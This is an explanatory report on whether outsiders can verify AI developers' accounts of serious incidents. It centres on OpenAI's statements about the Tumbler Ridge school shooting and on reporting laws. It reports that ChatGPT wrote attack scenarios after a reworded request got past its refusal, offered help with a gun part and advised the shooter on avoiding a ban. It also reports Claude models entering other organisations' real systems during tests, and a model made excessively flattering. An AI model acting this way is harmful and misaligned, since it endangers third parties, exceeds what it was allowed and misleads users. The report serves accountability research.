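# Self-Reported and Verifiable Accounts of What an AI System Did in a Serious Incident

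## What developers claim after an incident and what outsiders can check

The companies that develop AI chatbots, image generators and software agents mostly run them too, so they usually hold the only full record of what people asked a system for and what it produced. When a system plays a part in a shooting, a wave of abusive images or a break-in at another company, regulators, police, victims and reporters learn about its role mainly from the developer. A self-report is an account that the developer gives without letting outsiders compare it with the records. The developer may say that the model refused a request, that filters block nearly all requests of that kind, or, as OpenAI said after the 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, that staff closed the user's account months earlier.

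Even a true self-report can cause problems, because a developer that has left something out can publish the same sentence as a candid one, and readers outside the company cannot tell the difference. How much this matters depends on which records exist and who controls them.

### The path of one request

In a hypothetical case, a man with a consumer account asks a chatbot when the guards at a particular courthouse change shift and how someone might get a rifle past them. The chatbot declines. He then asks for a scene from a novel set in the same building. The chatbot writes two pages, parts of which a reader could use as a plan. Six weeks later, he attacks the courthouse.

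An account links a user's request to an email address, a time, and perhaps a payment card. It is weaker evidence of who made the request, because people share accounts and open second ones. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which describes how the company deals with violent users of ChatGPT, lists banning a user's other accounts among its measures.

The request then goes to an input filter, typically a classifier, which is a model that only scores content for signs of a forbidden purpose. Thorough filters are slow, so developers run faster ones first. In a 2025 technical report on a content-checking model, OpenAI said that small, fast classifiers select content for a slower reasoning model to examine, and that the slower check sometimes runs in parallel so the user doesn't have to wait. A request that scores low at the first stage may never reach the second.

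The request then goes to a model, or to one of several. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that sends each request to a fast model or a slower reasoning model, and smaller versions that take over once a user reaches a usage limit. Anthropic can block some questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry sent to its Fable 5 model and route them to another model, Opus 4.8, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. A product's name therefore does not show which model replied, and a "blocked" request may still have received an answer. The model also works from text that the user never sees, such as the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), and it may work through the problem in writing, in a chain of thought, before it answers.

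An output filter checks the model's answer, in some products while the model is still producing it. OpenAI checks both sides of a conversation with its GPT-Live-1 voice models in real time, and the system can interrupt a reply or end the call. The user can therefore receive something different from what the model generated, and an investigator needs to know which of the two a record contains.

Once the man receives the text, he can copy or forward it. The service also saves the exchange to a chat log, the stored record of requests and answers. ChatGPT keeps ordinary chats until the user deletes them, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. Deleting a chat hides it immediately and schedules it for erasure within 30 days, unless OpenAI has already unlinked it from the account or must keep it for security or legal reasons. A court order can also delay erasure, as OpenAI told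 its users during its dispute with *The New York Times*. Otherwise, if the man deletes both chats on the night he writes them, the developer's copies may be gone two weeks before the attack.

Whether misuse is stopped often depends on the last two steps, in which automated systems flag suspicious conversations and trained staff read the flagged ones in context. OpenAI says its reviewers can dismiss a case, ban the user or escalate, and that it notifies police when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk to others. A flag can also extend how long the record is kept. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives a limit of two years for flagged chats and seven years for their safety scores. A score can therefore remain after the chat has been deleted, when nobody can check whether the score was right.

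In an ordinary consumer service, control over these records looks roughly like this:

| Step | Record | Who holds it | Who could change or delete it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Login details, times, payment data | Developer; fragments at email and payment firms | Developer; the user can close the account |
| Input filter | Score or category, if the developer logs it | Developer | Developer |
| Model | Model version, system prompt, chain of thought | Developer | Developer |
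| Output filter | Score, and any text it held back | Developer | Developer |
| Delivery | Text or image on a device | User and any recipients | User and recipients, each for their own copy |
| Storage | Chat log | Developer | User, by deleting a chat; developer |
| Automated flag | Alert, category, time | Developer | Developer |
| Human review | Notes, ban, referral | Developer; police, if it refers the case | Developer, except for the police copy |

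"Developer" in the last column does not mean every employee. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, a policy for business users of its most capable models, only a few approved reviewers can open a stored conversation, and each access goes into a log they cannot alter. This protects against a prying employee but does less for a victim who doubts the company itself, since the log also belongs to Anthropic.

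Developers may not keep records of business use. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promises eligible firms that connect their own software to its models that OpenAI will keep neither prompts nor answers after processing, except for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material. The statement also previews a scheme in which automated systems look for patterns across a customer's requests and send OpenAI only the type and severity of a suspected risk. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of storage for its strongest models, arguing that some attacks become visible only across many requests. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reported that Anthropic dropped the requirement within three months, after regulated businesses objected. The replacement, described in Anthropic's *Developing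 Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, lets customers hold the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts and sends alerts to their staff. If the courthouse attacker had worked through such a customer, the developer might truthfully say that it does not know what the system wrote, and investigators would have to turn to the customer.

### Four kinds of claim

Suppose that after the attack the developer publishes a short statement. The developer says that the system wrote the suspect a fictional scene with no usable instructions, and that it refused his direct request for help. The developer also says that the system's safeguards (the training, filters, bans and reviews that should stop harmful outputs) catch more than 99 percent of such requests, and that the company banned him as soon as it became aware of the danger. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, though a hurried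 reader may take them as a single account.

The claim about the scene concerns what the system wrote on one occasion, and the best evidence is the text itself. Police may find a copy on the man's laptop and compare it with the chat log. They would want someone who knows courthouse security to judge whether the instructions were "usable".

To check a claim that the system refused a request, investigators need the request, the system's decision and whatever the user asked next, because a refusal means little if the system answered much the same question three minutes later.

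The 99 percent figure describes similar requests as a group, not this man's case. Checking it requires a count or a fair sample of all those requests, plus a rule for what counts as similar and what counts as caught. Developers publish figures that look like this, but they usually measure something else. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety document released with the model, reports a score of 0.998 for safe replies to a set of test prompts about severe biological misuse. The test covers only the model's replies, without the monitors used with it in practice, so the figure could understate the protection that the full system gives. The score is still an average over chosen prompts, and a court cannot use such an average to determine whether the courthouse request was one of the exceptions. Published figures can also contain honest mistakes. OpenAI revised the card's scores on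 a health benchmark within three weeks, after finding that it had misconfigured the test.

When a developer says it acted "as soon as it became aware", it is making a claim about people inside the company, and the chat log contains almost no evidence about that. A classifier may have flagged the request within a second, a reviewer may have read it four days later, and a manager may have decided the following week not to call the police. Which of these events counts as the company becoming aware is partly a legal question. The relevant evidence is in alert times, reviewers' notes, internal messages and testimony.

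### What it means to check a record

Now suppose the developer hands over a file containing the refused request. "Checking" it can mean four different things.

A record is authentic if it came from its stated source, here this account and this model, and nobody wrote it afterward. It has integrity if nobody has changed it since the system made it. An outsider can test integrity with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the data, if someone the developer does not control received the hash early enough. The record is complete if nothing that belongs in it is missing. It is fairly interpreted if an informed reader with no stake in the matter would accept the conclusion drawn from it.

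A file can pass some of these tests and fail others. If the developer includes an authentic, unaltered copy of the refused request but leaves out the novel scene, the file is misleading. Completeness also depends on what the file is supposed to cover. A complete chat covers less than the full history of a user's account, which may itself leave out a second account or the filters' decisions.

Even someone with all the records of an incident may be unable to explain it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what an investigator needs to explain a failure by an agent, an AI system that acts on its own through tools such as a browser: activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools. The paper notes that public incident databases rarely contain this material because reporting is voluntary and much of the material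 is sensitive. Two of its examples show why transcripts are not enough. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations because of a change to its system prompt, which users could not see in their own chats. A month earlier, an update had made one of OpenAI's models excessively flattering. OpenAI had all its records but could offer only the hypothesis that several changes, each apparently beneficial, had combined badly.

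### Why a refusal is harder to prove than an output

Outsiders can check a harmful output more easily than a refusal because the output leaves evidence outside the conversation. The victim of an abusive image can often find the image, and a company that an AI agent has broken into has traces on its own servers. Linking this evidence to a particular model may take work, but outsiders have something to start from. A refusal leaves at most a short apology on the screen of a user who has no reason to save it and who, after a serious incident, may be dead or under arrest. Even a saved screenshot is easy to fake, and it doesn't show whether the model answered later.

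Outsiders can refute the claim that a system never produces harmful images by finding one, but to confirm it they would need to see every exchange. *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (Kamimura, 2026), a proposal for logging refusals, cites the Grok incident of January 2026. By Kamimura's account, the system generated millions of harmful images while its provider maintained that moderation was working. Outsiders could find the images but had no way to check the refusals. This also hurts developers whose safeguards did work, because they cannot prove to an auditor that the system refused a given request.

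Kamimura acknowledges that a log entry would establish only that the developer claimed a refusal at a certain time, not that the refusal was correct. The log would also not show any output that bypassed it. Kamimura submitted the proposal to an internet standards body as an individual draft, and the body has not endorsed it.

### Where the demand for checkable claims came from

Calls for AI developers to make claims that outsiders can check predate the incidents that now prompt them. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) appeared when technology companies were publishing ethical principles that nobody outside could test. The report, several of whose lead authors worked at OpenAI, defines verifiable claims as falsifiable statements on which people can bring evidence and arguments to bear. It proposes drawing that evidence from institutions (outside audits,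 incident sharing), software (audit trails, comparable to an aircraft's flight recorder) and secure hardware. It also notes that developers have an incentive to report mainly good news, and that regularly sharing incidents would show that a company acknowledges some of them but would not prove, without further mechanisms, that it had shared them all.

In *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), the NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, held that those who release AI systems should be responsible for proving that the systems perform as claimed throughout their lives. It considered independent certification, and mandatory licensing for some systems, while noting the objection that licenses favor established companies. Certification mostly addresses the third kind of claim, about overall performance, and would reveal little about what happened in one man's conversation on one evening.

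Audits do not yet close the gap between what developers claim and what outsiders can check. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside experts with access to confidential material verify leading developers' safety claims, with extra reviews after serious incidents. It defines four levels of assurance for audits. Current practice reaches at most the lowest level, and an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest. The top two levels are not yet technically or organizationally feasible.

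### Five positions

Proposed alternatives fall into roughly five camps. Some people would keep relying on self-reports but penalize false ones, since the developer knows its own system best. Others would have courts and regulators compel developers to preserve and disclose the underlying records. Advocates of independent investigation want outsiders with access to the company's systems and staff to establish what happened, much as accident investigators do after a plane crash. Supporters of tamper-evident records want developers to log requests and outcomes as they occur, in a way that lets outsiders detect later changes or deletions. Many privacy advocates want developers to keep fewer records, because storing intimate conversations puts the people in them at risk, and they accept that some incidents will then be harder to reconstruct.

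## The Tumbler Ridge shooting: OpenAI's account and the chat records

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then drove to the local secondary school, where she killed five children and an educational assistant before shooting herself. She had been discussing violence with ChatGPT for months. Until September, everything the public knew about those conversations came from OpenAI or from anonymous sources who spoke to reporters. Leaked chats and court filings have since made it possible to check parts of the company's account, and a US judge has ordered more of the record to be made public.

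### What OpenAI said in February

*The Wall Street Journal* broke the story on February 20. According to Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*, the *Journal* cited anonymous sources in reporting that an automated system had flagged the shooter's descriptions of gun violence in June 2025 and that about a dozen employees had debated whether to call the police.

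OpenAI confirmed the ban the same day. In a statement covered in CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026), the company said it had considered going to the police but had not seen "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others," which was its threshold. It said it did not report users more readily because unannounced police visits to someone's home can cause distress and reporting raises privacy concerns. OpenAI also said it had contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) on its own initiative after the shooting, and the RCMP confirmed the contact.

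On February 26, OpenAI's vice president of global policy gave more detail in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. O'Leary (2026) wrote that human reviewers had examined the shooter's account after the automated flag, and that "based on what we could see at that time" the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning." She also disclosed that once the shooter's name became public, OpenAI found that the shooter had a second ChatGPT account, which its system for catching returning offenders had missed. The company gave that account to the police, but O'Leary did not tell the minister what was in it.

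OpenAI was more candid in the letter than in its first statement. It admitted that a safeguard had failed and that, under newer, more flexible criteria, it would have referred the June account to the police. But a reader could easily have concluded that the second account mattered only because OpenAI had found it late.

British Columbia said that OpenAI met provincial officials the day after the shooting and did not mention the account, according to *OpenAI failed to disclose Canadian trans shooter’s ChatGPT history*, an article in the partisan outlet The Post Millennial. Whether this was concealment depends on when OpenAI connected the account to the attacker, and only the company's internal records are likely to show that.

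### What the second account contained

In September, Mother Jones published the first description of the chats, based on material from the shooter's ChatGPT history and three anonymous sources. The magazine reported that she moved to the second account soon after the ban and used it until the day of the attack. She talked about firearms and explosives, imagined becoming famous as a killer, and uploaded photographs of her injuries. ChatGPT wrote violent stories for her and advised her on how to avoid another ban. On the morning or afternoon of the shooting, she asked it about past school shootings.

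Mother Jones published a second report in November, *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026). According to the report, ChatGPT praised a homemade gun part in a photograph the shooter uploaded and later offered to help improve it. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's questions for either article.

Outsiders have reason to be cautious about these reports, because the magazine's sources are anonymous and it chose which passages to quote. But the judge handling the lawsuits later wrote that many of the communications were already public through media coverage, which the judge would be unlikely to write if the published quotations were wrong. A US criminal case against an alleged co-conspirator, who has pleaded not guilty, offers some separate support. Prosecutors cite messages on Discord, a chat platform, in which the shooter discussed similar weapon parts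 and targets. Those messages support the reports of what she was planning, but they contain no evidence of what ChatGPT told her.

Most of the leaked chats date from after the June ban, so the employees who reviewed the first account could not have seen them. These later chats therefore don't show that the employees misjudged the evidence they had. The chats do show that the ban barely interrupted her use of ChatGPT, and that OpenAI's letter left out the most important fact about the second account, which is that ChatGPT kept helping her.

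### A refusal, then an answer

One exchange shows how a developer could mislead people with a genuine record. Mother Jones reported that in August 2025 the shooter asked ChatGPT for a scenario in which she attacked a college campus. ChatGPT replied that it could not help. She reworded the request, and ChatGPT wrote the scenario, including comments on the weapon and the likely number of casualties.

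The first half of this exchange, released on its own, would mislead in the same way as the courthouse file without the novel scene. Most readers would conclude that the safeguard had worked, even though the user got what she wanted on her second try. OpenAI has not used the exchange that way in its reported statements.

The same problem affects refusal statistics. An auditor who counts requests would find that ChatGPT refused one of two in the August exchange, even though the safeguard failed completely if judged by what the user was trying to obtain. In a December 2025 exchange, ChatGPT declined to help with a gun part, citing safety, but offered some general information about materials. When the shooter tried again, it gave her a recommendation. Someone compiling a refusal rate would have to decide whether the first, partly helpful reply counts as a refusal.

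The follow-up requests may also be in other chats or on other accounts. In this case, a search limited to the banned account would have missed both exchanges.

Selective quotation can also be unfair to the developer. Mother Jones included both of ChatGPT's answers from August. A critic who published only the second would hide that the model had at first declined, which is relevant to whether OpenAI had built any protection against such requests.

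### How OpenAI's statements compare with the evidence

A plaintiffs' lawyer had accused Chris Lehane, an OpenAI executive, of involvement in the decision not to contact the police. In September Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR that Lehane had no part in it, and denied that public relations or politics had influenced such decisions (*New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). In a November court filing, OpenAI's lawyers stated that none of the shooter's more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, and that from November 2025 her use had fallen from about 30 messages a day to about three. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reported both figures.

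| Date (2026) | OpenAI's statement | Kind of claim | How it stands in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 20 | It banned the account in June 2025 | What the company did | Accurate; the plaintiffs agree |
| February 20 and 26 | It saw no imminent and credible risk | What the company knew and judged | Incomplete and in dispute |
| February 26 | It found the second account only after the shooter's name became public | What the company knew | Uncheckable without internal records |
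| February 26 | It has a system to detect banned users who return | Safeguards in general | Incomplete; OpenAI admitted the failure here but gave no overall rate |
| February 26 | It would refer the June account today | A hypothetical decision | Uncheckable |
| September | Politics and public relations played no part | Motives inside the company | Uncheckable without documents and testimony |
| November | No message mentioned the school | What the user wrote | Checkable against the full log; incomplete as a picture of her interests |

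The statement about risk is the hardest to assess. McIntyre (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* that, according to the plaintiffs, two employees who reviewed the account believed the shooter posed a credible threat of serious physical harm and recommended contacting Canadian authorities. According to Michigan Public (2026), one complaint also alleges that the automated system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning." No court has tested these allegations.

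Even if the reports of internal disagreement are true, OpenAI's statement may be literally correct. Its threshold required the risk to be both credible and imminent. A reviewer could have believed the threat without expecting an attack soon, and the shooting came eight months later. "We did not identify" might also describe the company's final decision rather than the views of individual employees. But O'Leary did not mention that some of the people closest to the evidence had disagreed, which a minister reading the letter would want to know. She also did not quote the written criteria the reviewers applied in June 2025. Without those criteria and the flagged messages, outsiders cannot judge whether the reviewers applied the threshold correctly or whether the threshold itself was the problem.

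The November claim about the school is easier to check, since anyone with the complete log could search it. It may well be true, but it is narrow, because Mother Jones reported that the shooter discussed schools as targets with ChatGPT and asked about school shootings on the day of the attack. The fall in her use does not show that her remaining messages were harmless, since the December exchange about a gun part took place during the quieter period.

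The message totals also differ, and the difference is unexplained. OpenAI's lawyers referred to more than 10,000 messages, while the province and the local school district told the court that the full history held more than 29,000, on over 4,000 pages. The smaller figure may count only the user's messages, or the two figures may cover different periods. A claim that something appears nowhere in the record covers only the messages that were searched.

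### Who sought the records, and what they got

The police apparently had the easiest time obtaining the chat records. OpenAI gave them information after the shooting, including the second account. CityNews' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) reports that when an RCMP spokesman was asked in September whether officers had seen the conversations, he replied that every company that had received a request had complied. The RCMP has not published the chats, which is normal in a criminal investigation.

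Canada's federal government got a meeting and the letter. In March, Solomon asked OpenAI to review every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to refer each one to the RCMP, as Osman (2026) reported in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*. The request might have uncovered other dangerous users, but OpenAI, whose judgment was in question, would do the review itself. When Mother Jones published its report in September, Solomon's office said he had not known about the conversations it described.

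British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, asked OpenAI for the shooter's chat history, but the company refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). She disclosed the refusal on September 21 while announcing that the province was suing OpenAI in California for negligence. Sharma's party then lost a provincial election. In November she publicly urged the incoming premier to continue the suit, according to CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats ‘deeply disturbing’* (2026). The province was still a plaintiff in early December.

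The province's information and privacy commissioner, an independent official who enforces privacy law, has been trying the longest to get information from OpenAI. His office wrote to the company in February to ask about its policies and practices and the shooter's specific interactions with its products. According to the office's account in The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026), OpenAI did not comply, so the office opened a formal investigation in June and ordered the company to produce the information in September. OpenAI asked the Supreme Court of British Columbia to review the order, and the office announced the challenge in late October.

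The commissioner's office also wants to know how ChatGPT used personal information in its replies, such as details from uploaded files or from conversations with other users, and whether that use was appropriate given that replies may influence behavior. A transcript alone would probably not be enough to answer this, because it does not show where the model got a detail. OpenAI has cited privacy as a reason for caution throughout the affair, but that is a weaker reason with a privacy regulator than with a newspaper, because the regulator can examine documents without publishing them.

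Families of the victims and survivors began suing OpenAI in federal court in California in April, and by November there were 41 suits, including suits by the province and the school district. The plaintiffs gained enough access to the chats to quote them in their complaints, although OpenAI wanted those passages sealed. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss all the suits, arguing, among other things, that the First Amendment protects conversations with a chatbot and that it had no legal duty to warn the police.

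OpenAI has also argued that the cases belong in British Columbia. The choice of court affects which evidence the plaintiffs can obtain. MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026) reports that OpenAI pointed out that the police officers, school officials and mental-health providers are in Canada, where a California court cannot compel them to testify. The individual plaintiffs replied that nearly everyone who reviewed the shooter's account was in California. The evidence about why the shooting happened is mainly in Canada, while the evidence about what OpenAI knew in June 2025 is mostly in California.

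The press had no right to demand the chats from OpenAI, and reporters relied on leaks. Dow Jones, which publishes *The Wall Street Journal*, asked to intervene in the California litigation to have the records unsealed.

### The ruling of December 3

On December 3, 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley of the federal court for the Northern District of California largely rejected OpenAI's request for secrecy. US courts presume that the public may see court records, so a party that wants to seal documents like these must give specific and compelling reasons that outweigh that presumption. CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026) describes how Corley dealt with OpenAI's three arguments.

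OpenAI first argued that early disclosure could harm the RCMP's investigation. It said the RCMP had raised this concern in British Columbia courts, but it left the decision to Corley. She noted that no Canadian authority had asked her to seal anything. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the RCMP knew of the request and took no position, and that the province opposed sealing. Secrecy can protect an investigation, for instance by keeping witnesses from adjusting their stories, but Corley was unwilling to assume it was needed when the investigators had not told her so.

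The second argument relied on the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 US law. It generally bars companies that carry or store messages for the public from disclosing the contents, with exceptions such as when the sender or a recipient consents. Police can get the contents with a warrant. Because of the law, a person suing a neighbor usually cannot get the neighbor's emails from the email provider and has to demand them from the neighbor instead.

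Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the act applies to ChatGPT. ChatGPT is not easily compared with email, because an email provider carries messages from one person to another, while a ChatGPT user writes to a system that OpenAI runs and that system writes the reply. But the finding concerned what OpenAI had shown in this dispute, so another developer could raise the act again with a better argument. If a higher court accepted that argument, victims would find it much harder to get chat logs from developers.

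OpenAI's third argument was that British Columbia's privacy law weighed against disclosure. Corley called this a "vague reference." The sealing requests had been pending for more than a month, and no person or institution in the province had claimed a privacy interest. This is the least satisfying part of the reasoning, because the person with the most obvious interest is dead, and relatives or friends she discussed may not know that they appear in the logs. Still, OpenAI was asking to seal everything, and concern for particular people would justify removing only certain passages.

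Corley allowed the redaction of passages with practical guidance on making explosives or other weapons, and of one name in the province's complaint. The plaintiffs had also asked her to remove possible sexual content involving a minor. She refused, because a central issue in the cases is how ChatGPT responded to someone who identified herself as a minor struggling with her mental health. She declared the Dow Jones request moot.

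The plaintiffs' complaints are due on the public docket, without the other redactions, on December 8. The full chat logs are in a separate exhibit and will take longer. Corley gave the parties seven days to discuss which parts of the exhibit to redact and another fourteen to file a joint request, so the public may not see the logs before late December.

The complaints will contain passages the plaintiffs selected to support their case. With the full logs, readers could read Mother Jones's quotations in context and test OpenAI's claim about the school. They might also see what the reviewers saw in June 2025, though Infobae describes the exhibit as the history of "the account," so it may not include both accounts. The reviewers' notes and the messages in which employees argued about calling the police are separate records, and the plaintiffs may never obtain them if the court grants OpenAI's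 motion to dismiss.

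## The case for relying on developers' own reports

On the day the story broke, OpenAI confirmed that it had banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account. Outsiders did not learn what ChatGPT had written to her until seven months after the shooting, and then only through a leak. People who would keep relying on self-reports begin their case with this difference in speed. Most of them accept that a developer may slant its report, and they would address this by penalizing false statements.

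### What developers can do that outsiders cannot

Often only the developer can find out that an incident happened. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into other organizations' real systems during tests of their hacking skills. The company searched about 481 million transcripts for more cases. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. A police force could not have done this search, and an investigator who didn't know how the tests worked would have struggled to tell a real break-in from a simulated one.

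Speed matters most when the danger is ongoing. If an agent has found a security flaw in a hospital's server, the hospital needs to know that day, but getting the developer's records by court order could take months.

Developers also argue that they can tell the public what happened without exposing the people and systems involved. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026), which disclosed the false tip to Philadelphia police, leaves out the names of the affected organizations and some details of each case. Anthropic said it did this to avoid revealing weaknesses in the organizations' systems, and because the organizations had asked it to. OpenAI similarly cited users' privacy as a reason for not reporting more of them to the police.

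The fourth argument is that companies will admit to more incidents, including near misses that no outsider would have noticed, if their reports can't be used against them in court. An engineer who expects an incident report to be used as evidence in a lawsuit will write less in it, and the company's lawyers may cut some of the rest.

The Trump administration has come closest to adopting this position as policy. On September 29, 2026, it announced an accord with leading AI companies, and the vice president praised working with the industry instead of regulating it (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). President Trump called the accord "morally binding." OpenAI has treated reporting as something developers should work out with governments. In a statement that Infosecurity Magazine quoted, it acknowledged that the AI community has no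 clear standard yet for reporting misbehavior by models, and it promised a framework.

Few developers now argue that their own reports should be enough. Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill that would require the largest developers to report major incidents to the Commerce Department. But as Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains, the bill would also require outside evaluators to review each developer regularly and to report certain imminent risks themselves within 72 hours. State laws contain the purest forms of self-reporting.

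### The reporting laws

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Frontier developers are companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) presents reporting as a duty of large developers, but ZwillGen correctly notes that all frontier developers must report. The fines apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

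The report can be very short. The section of the law that CounselStack reproduces requires it to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model. The developer doesn't have to attach a chat log or any other evidence.

The law covers few incidents. Harm counts if it comes from a "catastrophic risk," which means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in one of several specified ways. Deaths or injuries also count if they result from the theft of a model or loss of control over it, as do some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. Eight people died at Tumbler Ridge besides the shooter, and nobody had stolen or lost control of the model, so OpenAI almost certainly would not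 have had to report the incident to California.

SB 53's ban on false statements is similarly narrow. It bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it, and bars large frontier developers from misstating their compliance with their own safety plans. The ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. It probably wouldn't cover a lie about what a chatbot told one violent user, although laws against deceiving consumers or investors might.

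New York's RAISE Act, whose final version the governor signed in March 2026, closely follows the California law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lists the same four items for an incident report. The main differences are a shorter deadline, higher fines for repeat violations and a new oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

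The European Union's AI Act has two sets of reporting duties. Article 55, the more relevant here, has applied since August 2025 to providers of the most capable general-purpose models. They must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay," and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2, 2026. Article 73 requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as some used in hiring or policing, to report serious incidents to national authorities. A general-purpose chatbot is usually not in that category, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules by up to 16 months.

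A voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed and Meta has not, defines "without undue delay" by setting deadlines. It also calls for much more information than California does, including the chain of events, the model's role in it and an analysis of the cause. Signatories send updates while an incident is open and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. They keep the relevant documentation for at least five years.

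| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, Article 55 and the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Serious incident, such as a death to which the model contributed |
| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
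| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours to an appropriate authority if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for most other serious harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
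| Status in early December 2026 | In force | In force from January 1, 2027 | In force; the Code is voluntary |

The EU's definition includes incidents that lead to a single death, even indirectly. If the Tumbler Ridge shooting had happened in France, OpenAI might have had ten days to file a first report once it had reason to think ChatGPT had contributed. The EU can also impose its heaviest fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers when the Commission demands information, though the power to demand it supports the case for compelled disclosure instead.

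Victims may learn little from any of these reports. California exempts the reports from its public-records law, though officials can share them with other parts of government. The state must begin publishing anonymized annual summaries by January 1, 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models*. Confidentiality fits the argument about candor, but a victim or reporter who knows something the developer left out may never see the report to notice the omission.

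The United States has no federal statute of this kind. In October 2026 the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, announced that companies must disclose incidents immediately and that this was "not optional." Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the task force named no penalty for failing to do so.

### When a penalty makes honesty pay

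Supporters of self-reporting need penalties to be large enough that lying doesn't pay. Let *G* be what a developer gains by misreporting if nobody finds out, *p* the chance of being caught, and *L* the total loss if it is caught. Honesty pays when

*p* × *L* > *G*.

Suppose a reporting law covered the hypothetical courthouse attack. The developer expects to lose $20 million in settlements and contracts if its report includes the fictional scene that the chatbot wrote. It could avoid that loss by leaving out the scene and reporting only the refusal, so *G* is $20 million. If someone later finds the scene, the developer loses the $20 million anyway and also pays a fine. With California's maximum fine, *L* is $21 million, so an honest report costs less on average only if the chance of being caught is above 20/21, or about 95 percent.

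The next table repeats the calculation for larger losses. One row adds $300 million in business lost when customers leave because the company lied. The last row applies the EU's maximum fine of 3 percent of annual turnover to a company with a turnover of $20 billion.

| Extra loss if caught | Total loss *L* | Honesty pays if the chance of being caught is above |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million fine (California) | $21 million | 95% |
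| $3 million fine (New York, repeat violation) | $23 million | 87% |
| $1 million fine and $300 million in lost business | $321 million | 6% |
| $600 million fine (EU) | $620 million | 3% |

The third row shows the best version of the argument. A company that sells software to banks and hospitals depends on their trust, and losing it could hurt the company far more than any fine under state law. Few executives would work through a formula like this one, and many employees would refuse to take part in a lie whatever the result.

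But every row depends on the chance of being caught, which self-reporting does not raise. If that chance is 2 percent, the expected loss is $420,000 under California's fine and $12.4 million under the EU's, both less than the $20 million gain. The total loss would have to exceed $1 billion for honest reporting to be more profitable. To be deterred, the company must also expect a regulator to prove the case. If outsiders have a 30 percent chance of spotting the omission, and the attorney general has a one-in-three chance of proving that it was not a good-faith error, the chance of a penalty is 10 percent.

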